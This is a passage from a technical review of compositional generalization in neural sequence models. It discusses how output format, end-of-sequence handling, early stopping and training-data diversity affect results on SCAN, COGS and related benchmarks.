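where p_write is the decoder's ordinary prediction, α_j is the attention it gives to input word x_j, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes to decide how far to rely on each route. To produce JUMP, the decoder now only has to attend to the word "jump" and use the table.

An LSTM that had scored 0 on "jump" reached 95 percent with a table that pairs words and symbols according to how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. With the same kind of table, accuracy on the "around right" test was only 2 percent. This second table was wrong. "Around" occurred only with "left" in that training set, so the statistics linked "around" to the action for turning left. A stricter method, which in its simplest form accepts a pair only if the word is both necessary and sufficient for the symbol, gave 92 percent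 on "jump" and 95 percent on "around right". The 2 percent score therefore doesn't prove that the two tests expose different faults, since a repair may fail because it was badly made as well as because the diagnosis was wrong.

*Rearranging the Familiar* gives better evidence that the two failures differ. It describes the "jump" failure as arguably more a problem of learning a new word quickly than one of compositionality. The "around right" test avoids that problem because every word in it is thoroughly familiar. When training included "around right" with every verb except "jump", an LSTM got 98.4 percent of commands containing "jump around right" correct. When training never combined "around" with "right", accuracy was 2.5 percent. An unrecognized verb can't explain that drop. The network also turned left on one of the four turns when given "walk around right" by itself, even though it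 correctly carried out "jump right after walk around right".

Architectures that score about equally badly on "jump" can also score very differently on other tests. Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021), in *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, found that a Transformer scored 3.4 percent on "jump" and 97.6 percent on "around right". For the earlier recurrent networks, they list 1.2 percent on "jump" and 2.5 percent on "around right". Anyone who saw only the "jump" scores would think the two designs shared a weakness, and might try the same fix on both.

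These four faults are not the only ones. The model in *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning with Latent Neural Grammars* (2021) cannot produce an output of length one, so it could learn nothing from the command "jump" on its own, the only training example that contains JUMP. The paper changed the example to "jump jump" with the output JUMP JUMP. Without that change, the model would have failed for a reason that has very little to do with composition.

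### Right answers from stored fragments

A high score can also have different causes. The phrase-storing learner needs only 102 phrases and two rules for joining them to cover all of SCAN. A training set made of a random 80 percent of the commands almost certainly contains every phrase, so this learner would score close to 100 percent. Yet it has no general knowledge of "twice", because it stores "walk twice" and "look twice" as unrelated entries.

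In the "jump" test, a system that joins stored phrases could handle only the commands that join a bare "jump" to another stored phrase, such as "walk and jump". These make up 326 of the 7,706 test commands, or 4.2 percent. Lake and Baroni's best network managed 1.2 percent, so their networks failed even on many commands that just require joining "jump" to a familiar phrase.

Bastings and colleagues tested how simple a network could be and still do well on SCAN. They removed the connection that feeds the decoder its own previous output, and the networks still scored 100 percent on the random split. They then trained the same designs on NACS, which reverses SCAN by giving the network the actions and having it produce a command. The decoder's previous output matters in this task because four left turns could be "turn around left" or "turn opposite left twice", and whether to add "twice" depends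 on which one the decoder has begun. The intact networks scored 99.8 percent on the random split of NACS, but the ones without the connection scored 61.1 and 51.2 percent.

On SCAN's "turn left" test, the networks without the connection scored 92.0 and 90.8 percent, while the intact ones scored 81.1 and 59.1 percent. Bastings and colleagues suggest that a network can do well on SCAN by moving a pointer along the command and translating word by word. Their experiment does not prove that ordinary networks do this, because the researchers trained each design separately on each task. But it does show that an architecture can score perfectly on SCAN's random split and still do badly when it has to keep track of its own output.

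### Competence, performance and valid tests

Psychologists have long had to infer hidden abilities from behaviour, and Vegner and colleagues borrow two of their distinctions. *Competence* is an underlying ability, and *performance* is what a system actually does, which noise, limited resources or error can distort. Representational systematicity is a competence, and behavioural systematicity is the performance that ideally results from it. To study a competence, researchers have to choose something observable to stand in for it, which is called *operationalization*. For example, they can measure memory by how many items from a list someone recalls. A test is valid if passing it requires the competence it is meant to measure.

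A subject can pass a test without having the ability it is meant to measure, or fail despite having it. In one task, an animal sees a pair of matching shapes and has to choose another matching pair over a mixed one. Researchers took success as evidence that the animal grasped the relation "same". Later experiments by Young and colleagues showed that some animals solved the task by responding to the amount of variety in a set of items, which doesn't require relational reasoning. A young child who knows that objects continue to exist when out of sight may still not search for a hidden toy because she is distracted or not interested. Psychologists still disagree about when children acquire this knowledge, partly because it is hard to design a test that measures only this knowledge.

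Vegner and colleagues apply this to neural networks by distinguishing three cases.

- *Systematic behaviour on an invalid test.* The network may have used a shortcut, so its success is not evidence of systematic representations. Failure on such a test is no more informative. Vegner and colleagues point to COGS, where a later version, ReCOGS, changed the form of the outputs but not their meaning, and the same models did much better on structural generalization.
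- *Systematic behaviour on a valid test.* Anyone who accepts Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument will infer that the network has systematic representations. Vegner and colleagues think that proof still requires looking inside. If a network behaved systematically without such representations, it would meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, which they say would be a major theoretical breakthrough.
- *Failure on a valid test.* Either the network lacks systematic representations, or it has them and does not use them, like the child who knows where the toy is but does not reach for it.

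Vegner and colleagues describe an example of the last possibility, an experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues in which a Transformer had to recombine hidden variables. The variables could be decoded from the network's internal activity, but the network still failed on out-of-distribution tasks. It succeeded only after the experimenters added a second network that received the decoded variables directly. In the "jump twice" example, a network that doesn't recognize the verb would lack a representation, whereas one that stops early has the representation it needs but fails at a later step.

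Vegner and colleagues' scheme depends on knowing which tests are valid, and researchers disagree about that too. Chaabouni and colleagues admit that, strictly speaking, nothing in the training data forces the answer JUMP JUMP for "jump twice". *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* discusses a proposal by Geiger and colleagues that a test is fair only if a simple learner could have learned everything it needs from the training set. This learner memorizes how each operation applies to each kind of argument. By that standard, all three structural tests in COGS are unfair, because the training data never puts the relevant kind of phrase in the tested position. *Type Diversity* rejects the standard as too strict, but if Geiger and colleagues are right, we can infer little about the network from a score of zero on these tests.

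### What behavioural tests can settle

Russin and colleagues (2024) argue in *From Frege to chatGPT* that the sense of compositionality that matters for Fodor and Pylyshyn's prediction is behavioural, so behavioural evidence can show whether a network has it. Researchers first proposed compositionality as a property of minds because it explained how people generalize. So if a network generalizes in the same way, the prediction that networks could not do so is false. Internal representations matter for the separate question of whether the network merely implements a classical system of symbols.

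This position is reasonable, and the four faults partly support it, because most of the tests that distinguish them are behavioural, such as giving the network a longer command or a made-up verb, or listing its errors. Hupkes and colleagues built separate behavioural tests for systematicity, coping with longer inputs, replacing words with synonyms, working out small parts before larger ones, and applying a rule too widely. Errors can be informative even when accuracy improves. Hupkes and colleagues report that convolutional networks, which process a sequence through small overlapping windows, do better than recurrent ones on SCAN but make unsystematic errors, which suggests that they have not fully mastered any of the rules.

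But a battery of tests can distinguish only between explanations its designers thought of, and it gives no direct evidence about a representation that the network has but does not use. *Type Diversity* says that researchers should blame the Transformer architecture for poor structural generalization only after they find the same result on several datasets and kinds of task, or identify a deficiency inside the model. Behavioural work can provide the first kind of evidence.

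For someone who only wants a working system, the cause of a failure may matter less than whether the failure occurs in use. Chaabouni and colleagues modified the Transformer, raising its accuracy on "jump" from 3.4 percent to as much as 43.0, and then tried one modified version on translation. With plenty of German–English training data, it was no better than the original. With little data, on translation between English and Nepali or Sinhala, it improved BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, by 3.6 to 13.1 percent. It also gained 14 percent on a test of new adjective–noun pairs in French. A developer can learn from these results when the skill is useful without examining hidden states. A diagnosis becomes valuable when the developer has to repair a failure or predict how the system will handle untested inputs.

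It is also unclear what researchers should look for inside a network. The table of faults assumes that a network has something recognizable as an encoding of "jump" and a plan to repeat it. Russin and colleagues call it an open question whether all the mechanisms that large language models learn will have such compact descriptions.

McCurdy and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Compositional Behavior*, surveyed researchers about compositional behaviour. They defined a model's behaviour as compositional if, whenever the model gives correct outputs for the parts of an input, alone or in other combinations, it also gives the correct output for the whole. The survey asked whether existing behavioural tests are enough to assess this ability. Other statements in the survey proposed stricter requirements. One would require researchers to find parts in the model's representations that people can interpret,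 another would also require them to show that the model uses those parts as expected, and a third would require them to connect the parts to something in the outside world. Respondents broadly accepted the behavioural definition and doubted that scale alone would produce the behaviour, but they disagreed about how to make progress.

Vegner and colleagues object that the definition leaves out the training data. They argue that we cannot judge whether a model has recombined parts systematically unless we know what the parts are and in which contexts they appeared during training. If a model gets "jump twice" right, it may have applied "twice" to a verb it was trained on only in isolation, or the training data may have contained the whole phrase many times.

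## Changing the output format and the training procedure

The simplest step beyond scoring a model is to examine its wrong outputs. Lake and Baroni did this for SCAN's length split, where their best network scored 20.8 percent and the design that did best across all their experiments scored 13.8. They first checked whether the errors came from the decoder picking the most probable action at each step, which can miss an output that is more probable as a whole. For almost every error, the network gave the wrong output a higher probability than the correct one, so a better search would not have helped.

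They then forced the decoder to produce outputs of the correct length. Accuracy rose from 20.8 to 60.2 percent for the best network and from 13.8 to 23.6 percent for the other design. Stopping at the wrong point therefore caused a large share of the best network's errors but a small share of the other's, although their original scores were only seven points apart. Even with the correct length, the best network's accuracy fell from 96 percent on commands that take 24 actions to 23 percent on those that take 48.

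Without help, the design that scored 13.8 percent succeeded only on commands of eight or nine words. In training, every output of 20 or more actions came from a command of that length, so the model seems to have learned that long outputs go with long commands. That pattern doesn't hold for "jump around left thrice", which has four words but produces 24 actions.

Kim and Linzen found that in 90.3 percent of the errors on the two COGS tests that require deeper nesting, the decoder produced the end-of-sequence token too soon. In another 3 percent, the output ran past 1,000 tokens, more than twice the length of the longest correct answer. Only 0.5 percent had the right structure but the wrong numbers on the variables. The Transformer also got just 13 percent of in-distribution test sentences right when the output was longer than 95 tokens, so it handled long outputs badly even without deeper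 nesting. The LSTMs got 68 percent of those right but at most 2 percent of the deeper chains of prepositional phrases, which suggests that depth was a separate problem for them.

An output that ends too soon doesn't show why the decoder stopped. The decoder may have learned to stop near a certain position, lost information about the command, or reached a point where it needed a symbol it had never produced. To distinguish between these causes, researchers have to change part of the setup and retrain the network.

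### Why outputs end too soon

Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, removed the end-of-sequence token from SCAN's training data. Networks trained this way never stop by themselves, so the researchers let them run on and cut the output at the correct length. For comparison, they did the same with ordinary networks, which they prevented from producing the token. These are the accuracies on the original length split:

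| Training and test | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the token, stops by itself | 16 | 0 |
| Trained with the token, cut at the correct length | 18 | 53 |
| Trained without the token, cut at the correct length | 61 | 58 |

Most of the Transformer's gain came from supplying the output length. The LSTM gained almost nothing until the end-of-sequence token was also removed from training. Learning when to stop had evidently made the LSTM worse at choosing the right actions late in a sequence.

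Plots of the LSTM's hidden states suggest how training with an end-of-sequence token contributes to errors. Once that token became the most probable choice, the ordinary network's hidden state stayed in one cluster. If the researchers then blocked the token, the network tended to repeat its last action or produce unrelated ones. The network trained without the token had no such cluster, and its hidden state kept changing. This links the errors to the clustering of hidden states, but the evidence is correlational. The plots also show only two directions of variation, which together account for less than 30 percent of the total.

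Supplying the correct length also reveals part of the answer. "Walk around left thrice" means alternating LTURN and WALK for 24 actions, so a decoder that keeps alternating until it reaches the supplied length gets the command right without counting to three. Newman and colleagues found that their more successful network completed "thrice" commands by repeating its last few actions.

They also point out that the length split tests more than length, because about 80 percent of its test commands contain one of the eight 24-action phrases missing from the training set. So they made new splits with higher cutoffs, which put some of these phrases in the training set. With a cutoff of 26, the LSTM trained without the token reached 83 percent. On German–English translation, removing the token made no consistent difference, perhaps because real sentences contain subtler clues to their length.

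A network that cannot stop by itself is of little practical use. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, found that Transformers can stop at the right point unaided if they use a relative rather than an absolute code for the order of the tokens. A Transformer needs such a code because it handles all positions in parallel. An *absolute* code marks each token as first, second, third and so on, which allows the network to tie stopping to particular positions. A *relative* code gives the attention heads only the distance between two tokens. With training outputs of up to 27 actions, a three-layer Transformer got 30 percent right with the absolute code and 100 percent with the relative one.

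With the original cutoff of 22, the relative code brought accuracy to only 20 percent, roughly the share of test commands without any of the eight missing phrases. This suggests that the network had overcome the problem of length and was failing on the unfamiliar phrases, but confirming that would require checking which commands it got right. Csordás and colleagues also attribute the poor results at low cutoffs to combinations absent from the training data.

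### When to stop training

Researchers often use *early stopping*, which ends training when results on a *validation set* (examples set aside to monitor progress) no longer improve. Kim and Linzen checked results on COGS every 500 steps and stopped training after five checks without improvement. Their validation set contained in-distribution sentences, which networks learn quickly on COGS. When Csordás and colleagues switched off early stopping in the original code, accuracy on the generalization cases rose from 35 to 65 percent.

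They then reached 81 percent by changing a few other settings, including the size of the word and position codes. A Transformer with absolute positions adds the two codes together, so their relative sizes matter. After the same number of training steps, three ways of scaling them gave between 62 and 80 percent on the generalization cases. All three scored 100 percent on the in-distribution validation set, so validation accuracy gave no reason to prefer one over another.

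The same study covered several other datasets, including PCFG, which Csordás and colleagues took from Hupkes and colleagues. In PCFG, the network has to apply operations such as copying and reversing to lists of symbols.

| Test | Earlier Transformer result | Best result, Csordás and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| COGS, generalization | 35 | 81 |
| PCFG, longer inputs | 50 | 85 |
| PCFG, new combinations | 72 | 96 |
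| SCAN, training outputs up to 26 actions | 0 | 100 |
| CFQ, longer outputs | about 66 | 81 |
| CFQ, average of MCD splits | 19 | 20 |

On PCFG, longer training alone accounted for 15 points of the improvement in each row. Performance on the MCD splits of CFQ hardly changed, so these settings are not the main reason those splits are hard.

A Transformer trained only on COGS in 2021 scored within three points of the 83.9 percent that Llama, with eight billion weights and extensive pretraining, reached in 2026. Most of the apparent advance from 35 percent therefore didn't require a larger model or more data.

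But the new settings helped only with lexical generalization. According to a breakdown in *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023), the improved Transformer scores 95 percent on the lexical cases and 0 on all three structural ones. *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (2022) reports similar results for a pretrained T5 fine-tuned on COGS, which scores 97 percent on the lexical cases and 0, 0 and 9 percent on the structural ones. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) recommends reporting lexical and structural generalization separately for this reason.

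Longer training can help networks learn structural rules on other tasks. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained Transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both a rule about word order and a rule about sentence structure. Only the structural rule works on the test sentences. Average accuracy was below 40 percent when early stopping would have ended training, but it eventually rose to nearly 90 percent. Very shallow and very deep networks rarely learned the structural rule.

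Longer training doesn't always solve the problem, though. In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), some random seeds produced networks whose out-of-distribution accuracy kept swinging up and down while their in-distribution accuracy stayed steady. The final score of such a network depends partly on when training ends. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), image-recognition networks trained for up to 240 times as many steps as usual. They learned their training images perfectly, but at best they settled on imperfect solutions, and some got worse even on in-distribution images.

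One remedy is a validation set that requires generalization. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) builds one from the harder training examples and a manageable part of the test distribution. This helps identify networks that generalize, but it uses information about the test, so the final score is no longer evidence about how a network performs on a kind of novelty nobody prepared for. Csordás and colleagues suggest making the test harder than the validation set, or using different datasets for the two.

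They also warn against selecting a network by its *loss* on such a set. Training programs usually monitor the loss, which is high when a network gives the correct tokens a low probability. On the generalization tests of COGS and CFQ, loss and accuracy rose together, because the network became more confident in its wrong answers faster than it improved on the right ones. Selecting the network with the lowest loss would therefore have meant rejecting a more accurate one.

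### Reversing the task

Another way to change a benchmark is to swap its inputs and outputs, as Bastings and colleagues did when they turned SCAN into NACS. They did this because SCAN requires a decoder to remember little of what it has already produced. The actions for a phrase depend only on that phrase and number at most 24, repetition requires only counting, and "after" reorders a command at most once. They suspected that a more powerful decoder might even do worse on SCAN because it could learn accidental patterns in the training outputs.

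As the last section described, cutting the link to previous outputs left accuracy on SCAN's random split at 100 percent but lowered it sharply on NACS. Reversing the task also lowers accuracy on the "jump" test. With 16 additional "jump" commands, a recurrent network with attention reached 98.3 percent on SCAN. On NACS, the same design reached only 23.5 percent with 16 and 42.0 percent with 32, even though NACS scoring accepts any command that produces the given actions. A few examples are therefore enough to teach a network to translate "jump" into actions in new contexts, but not to recover the commands from the actions.

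Bastings and colleagues consider NACS closer to realistic tasks, but their own translation experiment gives this view limited support. Removing the same link from an English–French system lowered its score by less than two BLEU points in either translation direction, so the system's memory of its own output mattered much less there than the NACS results would suggest.

### Rewriting the logical forms of COGS

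COGS is meant to test whether a network can work out what a sentence means, but it scores the network on reproducing one particular string, even though many others would express the same meaning. Wu and colleagues changed the output format and retrained LSTMs and Transformers, with 20 random seeds for each experiment.

Their smallest change was to delete redundant symbols. COGS writes a variable such as x3 as three tokens, "x", "_" and "3", although the number alone would identify it. Removing the first two tokens raised the Transformer's accuracy on names used as objects from 74.4 to 91.9 percent when the names had occurred only as subjects in training, and from 62.4 to 81.1 percent when they had occurred only in isolation.

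Wu and colleagues think this has to do with what usually follows a comma. In the original training data, "x" follows a comma 44,846 times, while the most frequent name, "Emma", does so only 4,279 times. A decoder that has to write a rare name after a comma is therefore strongly biased towards "x". When the "x" is removed, the alternatives to the name are many different numbers, none of them nearly as frequent as "x" was. The effect was less regular in the LSTM. On isolated names used as subjects, its accuracy rose from 69.0 to 88.1 percent when the researchers also deleted the parentheses, and fell to 65.4 percent when they deleted the commas too.

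Deleting symbols did little for the structural cases, where the variable numbers cause trouble. The numbers follow word positions, so deeper nesting, which makes sentences longer, also requires higher numbers. If 47 is the highest number in the training outputs, the network has a token for 48, but its representation is still random because training has never adjusted it. The network must then use this untrained token when a test sentence needs a variable called 48. Kim and Linzen had chosen this numbering to make new variables easier, because a network could in principle learn that the word at position 48 always goes with the number 48.

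To separate length from depth, Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples into longer ones and renumbered the variables, which gave high variable numbers without deeper nesting. With up to 3,072 of these examples in the training data, both architectures scored well above the best published results on the depth cases, so depth itself was not the main obstacle.

This seems to conflict with Kim and Linzen's finding that only 0.5 percent of depth errors consisted solely of wrong numbers. But an output that ends too soon may end before it reaches the first unfamiliar number, in which case they would have counted only the early ending. The joined examples don't identify the cause either, because they made high numbers, late positions and long outputs familiar together. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* attributes the errors to the unseen variable names.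 It describes the two depth cases as practically impossible for such networks and leaves them out of its experiments.

The third structural case, subjects with a modifier, was harder to fix. In sentences like "Noah ate the cake on the plate", the modified noun comes late, so its variable has a fairly high number, and the term that links the cake to the plate never comes first among the relations in the output. In "The cake on the table burned", the cake is x1 and the linking term comes first. Wu and colleagues found that the networks never put the linking term first, and that the first variable they wrote in such a term always had a number that had occurred in that position in training.

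They tried to break this pattern without adding new meanings. In 5 percent of the relevant training sentences, they moved the object to the front (*preposing*), so that "Emma was sold the box in the tent" became "The box in the tent Emma was sold". They also inserted the filler word "um" throughout some sentences, which shifts the numbering without changing the meaning.

| Training data | LSTM | Transformer |
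|---|---|---|
| Original COGS | 0 | 0 |
| With preposing | 8.1 | 18.6 |
| With preposing and filler words | 8.7 | 20.5 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from preposing, which changes the format but also gives the network examples of a modified noun at the beginning of a sentence, although still as an object. Wu and colleagues got higher scores by adding a new kind of modifier, but that changes the content of the training data as well as its format.

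They combined the changes in a new benchmark, ReCOGS. For "Liam saw a dog", the required output changes as follows:

- COGS: `see.agent(x_1,Liam) AND see.theme(x_1,x_3) AND dog(x_3)`
- ReCOGS: `Liam(12); dog(30); see(7) AND agent(7,12) AND theme(7,30)`

ReCOGS numbers its variables at random, and its scoring accepts any order of the terms and any consistent renaming of the variables. On subjects with a modifier, accuracy rose from 0 to 13.4 percent for the LSTM and to 4.5 percent for the Transformer. The case is therefore not impossible for either model, but the Transformer did far better, reaching 20.5 percent, with preposing and filler words alone.

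Random numbering probably explains much of that difference. Both architectures improved when Wu and colleagues restored the position-based numbers and kept the other changes. The original numbering had therefore made COGS too hard in some places and too easy in others, because a network could name a variable by looking up a position instead of keeping track of which number stood for which thing.

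A new format is a fair test only if it preserves the meaning. Wu and colleagues object to an earlier version of COGS in which Qiu and colleagues removed the variables. That version represents "A zebra needs to walk" with two unconnected zebras, so the representation could also mean that one zebra needs a different one to walk. Models score much better on this version, but it no longer requires them to show that the same zebra needs to walk and does the walking.

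Even the order of the terms in the output can matter. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* describes an experiment on questions such as "Whom did a boy return a jacket to?", in which the logical form marks the unknown person with a question mark. If the terms follow the order of the words, the network has to write what the boy returned before it has introduced the jacket. In every training question, the output used the question mark for any role whose participant it had not yet introduced. Networks followed this pattern and wrote the question mark for the jacket, then again, correctly, for the person. The question mark appeared more than once in 63.2 percent of outputs, but this fell to 18.1 percent when the researchers reordered the terms to put the jacket first.

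The evidence for a cause is unusually good here because the researchers found a characteristic error, a pattern in the training data that would produce it, and a change in order that removed most of it. But with the new order, accuracy on subjects modified by a relative clause fell from slightly above zero back to exactly zero.

Experiments like these can show that part of a failure came from the output format or the training procedure, but they reveal much less about the errors that remain. With preposing and filler words, the Transformer still gets four out of five modified subjects wrong, while its accuracy on many lexical cases is close to 100 percent. Rewriting the output again would not show whether the model fails to treat "the cake on the table" as the same kind of phrase as "the cake", or represents the phrase correctly and then connects the wrong noun to the verb.

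## Changing the training data

Researchers can also change only the training examples and keep the network, output format and test the same. The simplest change is to add some of the examples that SCAN's "jump" split withholds. When Lake and Baroni added composed commands such as "jump twice", accuracy rose with the number of commands, as it did in the experiment by Bastings and colleagues described earlier. Kim and Linzen raised the number of COGS training examples that introduce each test word from one to 100. All three of their networks improved significantly, though the change applied only to the lexical cases.

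More exposure to a word helps, but it also makes the test easier. Once "jump" appears in composed commands in the training data, the network no longer has to combine a word it was trained on only in isolation.

### More verbs, but no more "jump"

In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) helped models generalize without giving them more information about "jump". In the original split, models can learn how verbs like "jump" combine with modifiers from only three other verbs ("walk", "run" and "look"). Patel and colleagues added new verbs, such as "swim" and "clap", each with its own action, and removed original commands so that the training set did not grow. "Jump" still occurred only on its own, and the test stayed the same.

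The accuracy of both LSTMs and Transformers rose with the number of verbs in the training data until it was nearly perfect. When the training data had 100 verbs and the test used ten isolated words instead of one, the best Transformer got 94.5 percent of 77,060 commands right. Transformers could also do well with only 2,000 training commands, less than a fifth of the original number. A near-zero score on the original split is therefore not evidence that these architectures cannot do the task.

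The number of verbs matters only if they appear in enough contexts. In one version of the training data, a tenth of the verbs appeared in 500 composed commands each, three tenths in ten each, and the rest in one each. Transformers trained on this data struggled on the "jump" test.

The number of supporting words may also help explain why Transformers can do much better on isolated words in COGS than on "jump". COGS has 80 verbs, 40 common nouns and 20 proper nouns that show how its isolated words should behave. When Patel and colleagues included fewer of these words but kept the training set at 2,500 examples, accuracy fell.

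They also ran an experiment, much like the "dax" test described earlier, to find out whether the network fails because it doesn't recognize the verb or because it can't produce the action in new positions. They changed the meaning of "jump" to WALK in both training and test. In training, the word still occurred only on its own, but its action now occurred in many commands, and a Transformer scored almost 100 percent. This favours the second explanation. It doesn't rule out the first, because giving "jump" and "walk" the same output may have taught the network to encode the two words alike. The experiment with extra verbs also shows that the problem with the unfamiliar action isn't permanent, since JUMP still occurred only on its own there.

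### From verbs to phrases

Adding verbs to the training data helps a model handle a new verb, and Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, propose that the same principle applies to phrases. They define the *type diversity* of a category, such as noun phrase, as the number of different constructors (grammar rules) that build expressions of that category. One constructor builds "a cat" and "the mice" from an article and a noun, and another builds "a cat on a mat" and "mice in the attic". Putting new nouns into these patterns doesn't increase the type diversity of noun phrases, but adding a pattern such as "a cat that slept" does. Each verb in the vocabulary counts as a constructor of the category verb, so Patel and colleagues also increased type diversity when they added verbs.

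COGS has between 20 and about 400 words in each lexical category, but only three ways to build a noun phrase: a noun with an article, a noun with a prepositional phrase, and a name. Moisio and colleagues argue that this difference explains why Transformers do well on many lexical cases and fail on subjects with a modifier. The counts depend on which grammar a researcher chooses, although few grammarians would deny that "a cat" and "a cat on a mat" belong to the same category.

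They first tested this idea on an earlier result. Wu and colleagues had added participial phrases, as in "A leaf painting the spaceship froze", to 15 percent of the COGS training sentences, in both subjects and objects. On subjects with a prepositional phrase, accuracy rose from 0 to 24.7 percent for the Transformer and from 0 to 54.9 percent for the LSTM. Their explanation, as for preposing, was that modified nouns now also occurred early in the sentence.

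If that were the whole explanation, participial phrases only in subjects should help just as much, because subjects come early. So Moisio and colleagues removed these phrases from the objects. They did this both with a separate term for participial phrases in the logical form and with the term COGS already uses for prepositional phrases. The table gives the Transformer's accuracy in percent.

| Participial phrases in training | Separate term | Same term as prepositional phrases |
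|---|---|---|
| In subjects and objects | 32.0 | 83.8 |
| In subjects only | 0.2 | 81.8 |

With a separate term, nearly all of the benefit disappeared. Moisio and colleagues propose that a network can learn that the two kinds of phrase belong to one category if both occur in objects. It can then apply what it has learned about participial phrases to prepositional ones, including that they can be part of a subject. If participial phrases occur only in subjects, the two kinds never share a position. With the same term, "painting" works like another preposition, so the network has in effect already seen prepositional phrases in subjects, and the test becomes one of lexical generalization.

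This is strong evidence against early positions as the main cause, at least for Transformers. Moisio and colleagues did not test LSTMs, which had gained more from the participial phrases. The result also shows that accuracy depends on where the new constructors occur, as with the extra verbs, and not just on how many there are. The training data contains the same number of noun-phrase constructors whether participial phrases occur in one position or two, but accuracy was 0.2 percent in one case and 32.0 percent in the other.

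### Adding structures to COGS and SCAN

Moisio and colleagues then rebuilt COGS with a slightly different output format and added different kinds of variety to the training data, one at a time. No training set contained a subject with a prepositional phrase. Each row of the table includes the additions from the rows above it, and the figures are averages over 12 random seeds.

| Training data | Accuracy on subjects with a prepositional phrase | Standard deviation |
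|---|---|---|
| Original types of sentence | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| + participial phrases in subjects | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| + participial phrases in objects | 16.8 | 8.5 |
| + adjectives | 26.0 | 13.7 |
| + relative clauses | 55.4 | 18.2 |
| + plural nouns | 69.3 | 12.7 |
| + more verb tenses | 73.3 | 10.2 |
| + two artificial structures | 92.4 | 1.9 |

The additions made the training data about 60 percent larger, so Moisio and colleagues checked whether size alone could explain the improvement. They enlarged the original data by the same amount, using sentences with the same structures but different words. Accuracy was 1.7 percent with these extra sentences and 2.1 percent without them.

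The verb tenses were another test of this hypothesis. They add variety to the data but not to noun phrases, so they should not improve accuracy if the hypothesis is correct. Accuracy rose by four points, less than half the standard deviation.

The last row is harder to interpret. The artificial structures have the form "the dog a2 a deck", with a made-up word in place of a preposition. Their logical form is much like that of "the dog on a deck", except that the term linking the dog to the deck has a different name. Some of the 19-point gain may therefore come from similarity to the test case rather than from diversity in general. Moisio and colleagues suspect a similar effect in an experiment by Misra and Mahowald (2024), in which phrases such as "the beautiful five days" helped language models learn "a beautiful five days". This objection applies less to the natural additions, which had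 already raised accuracy to about 70 percent.

To compare lexical and structural cases more directly, Moisio and colleagues made 120 variants of SCAN and trained 14 Transformers on each. They varied the diversity of three categories and tested one constructor from each category, which occurred in training in only a single simple example:

- Among verbs, the test word was "jump", and the training data included up to 90 made-up verbs.
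- Among verb phrases, the test case was "opposite". The training data included up to 90 new patterns, such as "walk avaa left", which means LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN.
- The largest category replaced "twice" and "thrice" with made-up words that arrange three phrases in a certain order. The test word put the second phrase first, then the third, then the first. The training data included up to 16 other new arrangements.

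In all three categories, accuracy was between 0 and 3 percent with little diversity and between 60 and 90 percent with a lot. Structural cases were no harder than lexical ones with similar support in the training data. But every structure in these variants has its own marker word, such as "opposite" or "avaa", so learning a new structure looks a lot like learning a new word. Prepositional phrases in COGS have no single marker word.

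The amount of diversity needed also differed. Adding ten verbs and nothing in the other categories brought accuracy on "jump" to only 3 percent, whereas a handful of noun-phrase structures was enough to reach 55 percent in COGS. Type diversity can explain why one version of a dataset is easier than another, but networks don't start to generalize at a fixed number of types.

Diversity in one category can also make another harder to learn. When Moisio and colleagues added 90 verb-phrase patterns to training data with 90 extra verbs, accuracy on "jump" fell from 93 to 76 percent. They kept the training sets about the same size, so more patterns meant fewer examples of each.

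Moisio and colleagues raised average accuracy on SLOG, the extension of COGS that concentrates on structure, from 27.7 to 47.7 percent by combining all their changes. More varied noun phrases accounted for most of the gain. They raised accuracy on subjects with a prepositional phrase from nearly zero to about 35 percent, but accuracy on subjects with a relative clause reached only 1.8 percent. Accuracy usually levelled off before reaching 100 percent, and Moisio and colleagues don't claim that enough diversity would produce perfect or human-level generalization.

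### The conflict with compound divergence

Keysers and colleagues found that accuracy on CFQ falls as compound divergence rises. In the SCAN variants, accuracy rose with compound divergence, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.96 in the three categories. Moisio and colleagues conclude that compound divergence cannot be the main reason compositional generalization is difficult.

The two results are compatible because the studies increased divergence in different ways. Keysers and colleagues split the data so that the test contained more combinations that were rare or missing in training. Moisio and colleagues kept the test the same and added constructors that the test never uses to the training data. This also makes the two sets less alike, but it gives the network more to learn from.

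For example, suppose half of the training commands are "walk twice" and half are "run twice", and the test has the same mix. Compound and atom divergence are both 0. Adding eight other verbs with "twice" to the training data, so that all ten verbs are equally common there, raises compound divergence to 0.15 by the formulas given earlier, although the test still contains no new combination.

In the same example, atom divergence rises even more, to 0.28, whereas Keysers and colleagues kept it close to zero in their hardest splits. Because atom divergence rose along with compound divergence in the SCAN variants, these variants don't contradict the CFQ result for splits with nearly identical atoms. They do show that we can't judge how hard a split is from its compound divergence score without knowing what raised the score.

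### Whether the training data is sufficient

Since a few more kinds of noun phrase can raise accuracy from 2 percent to about 70, it may have been unreasonable to expect a network to learn the task from the original data. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, proposed the fairness standard mentioned earlier as a formal way to decide this. They treat a task as a tree of functions, each of which takes the results of the functions below it as input. Their baseline learner knows the tree, sees the correct result at every step, and memorizes what each function returned for each input. A training set is *fair* if this learner can learn the whole task from it, which is guaranteed if every function receives each of its possible inputs at least once.

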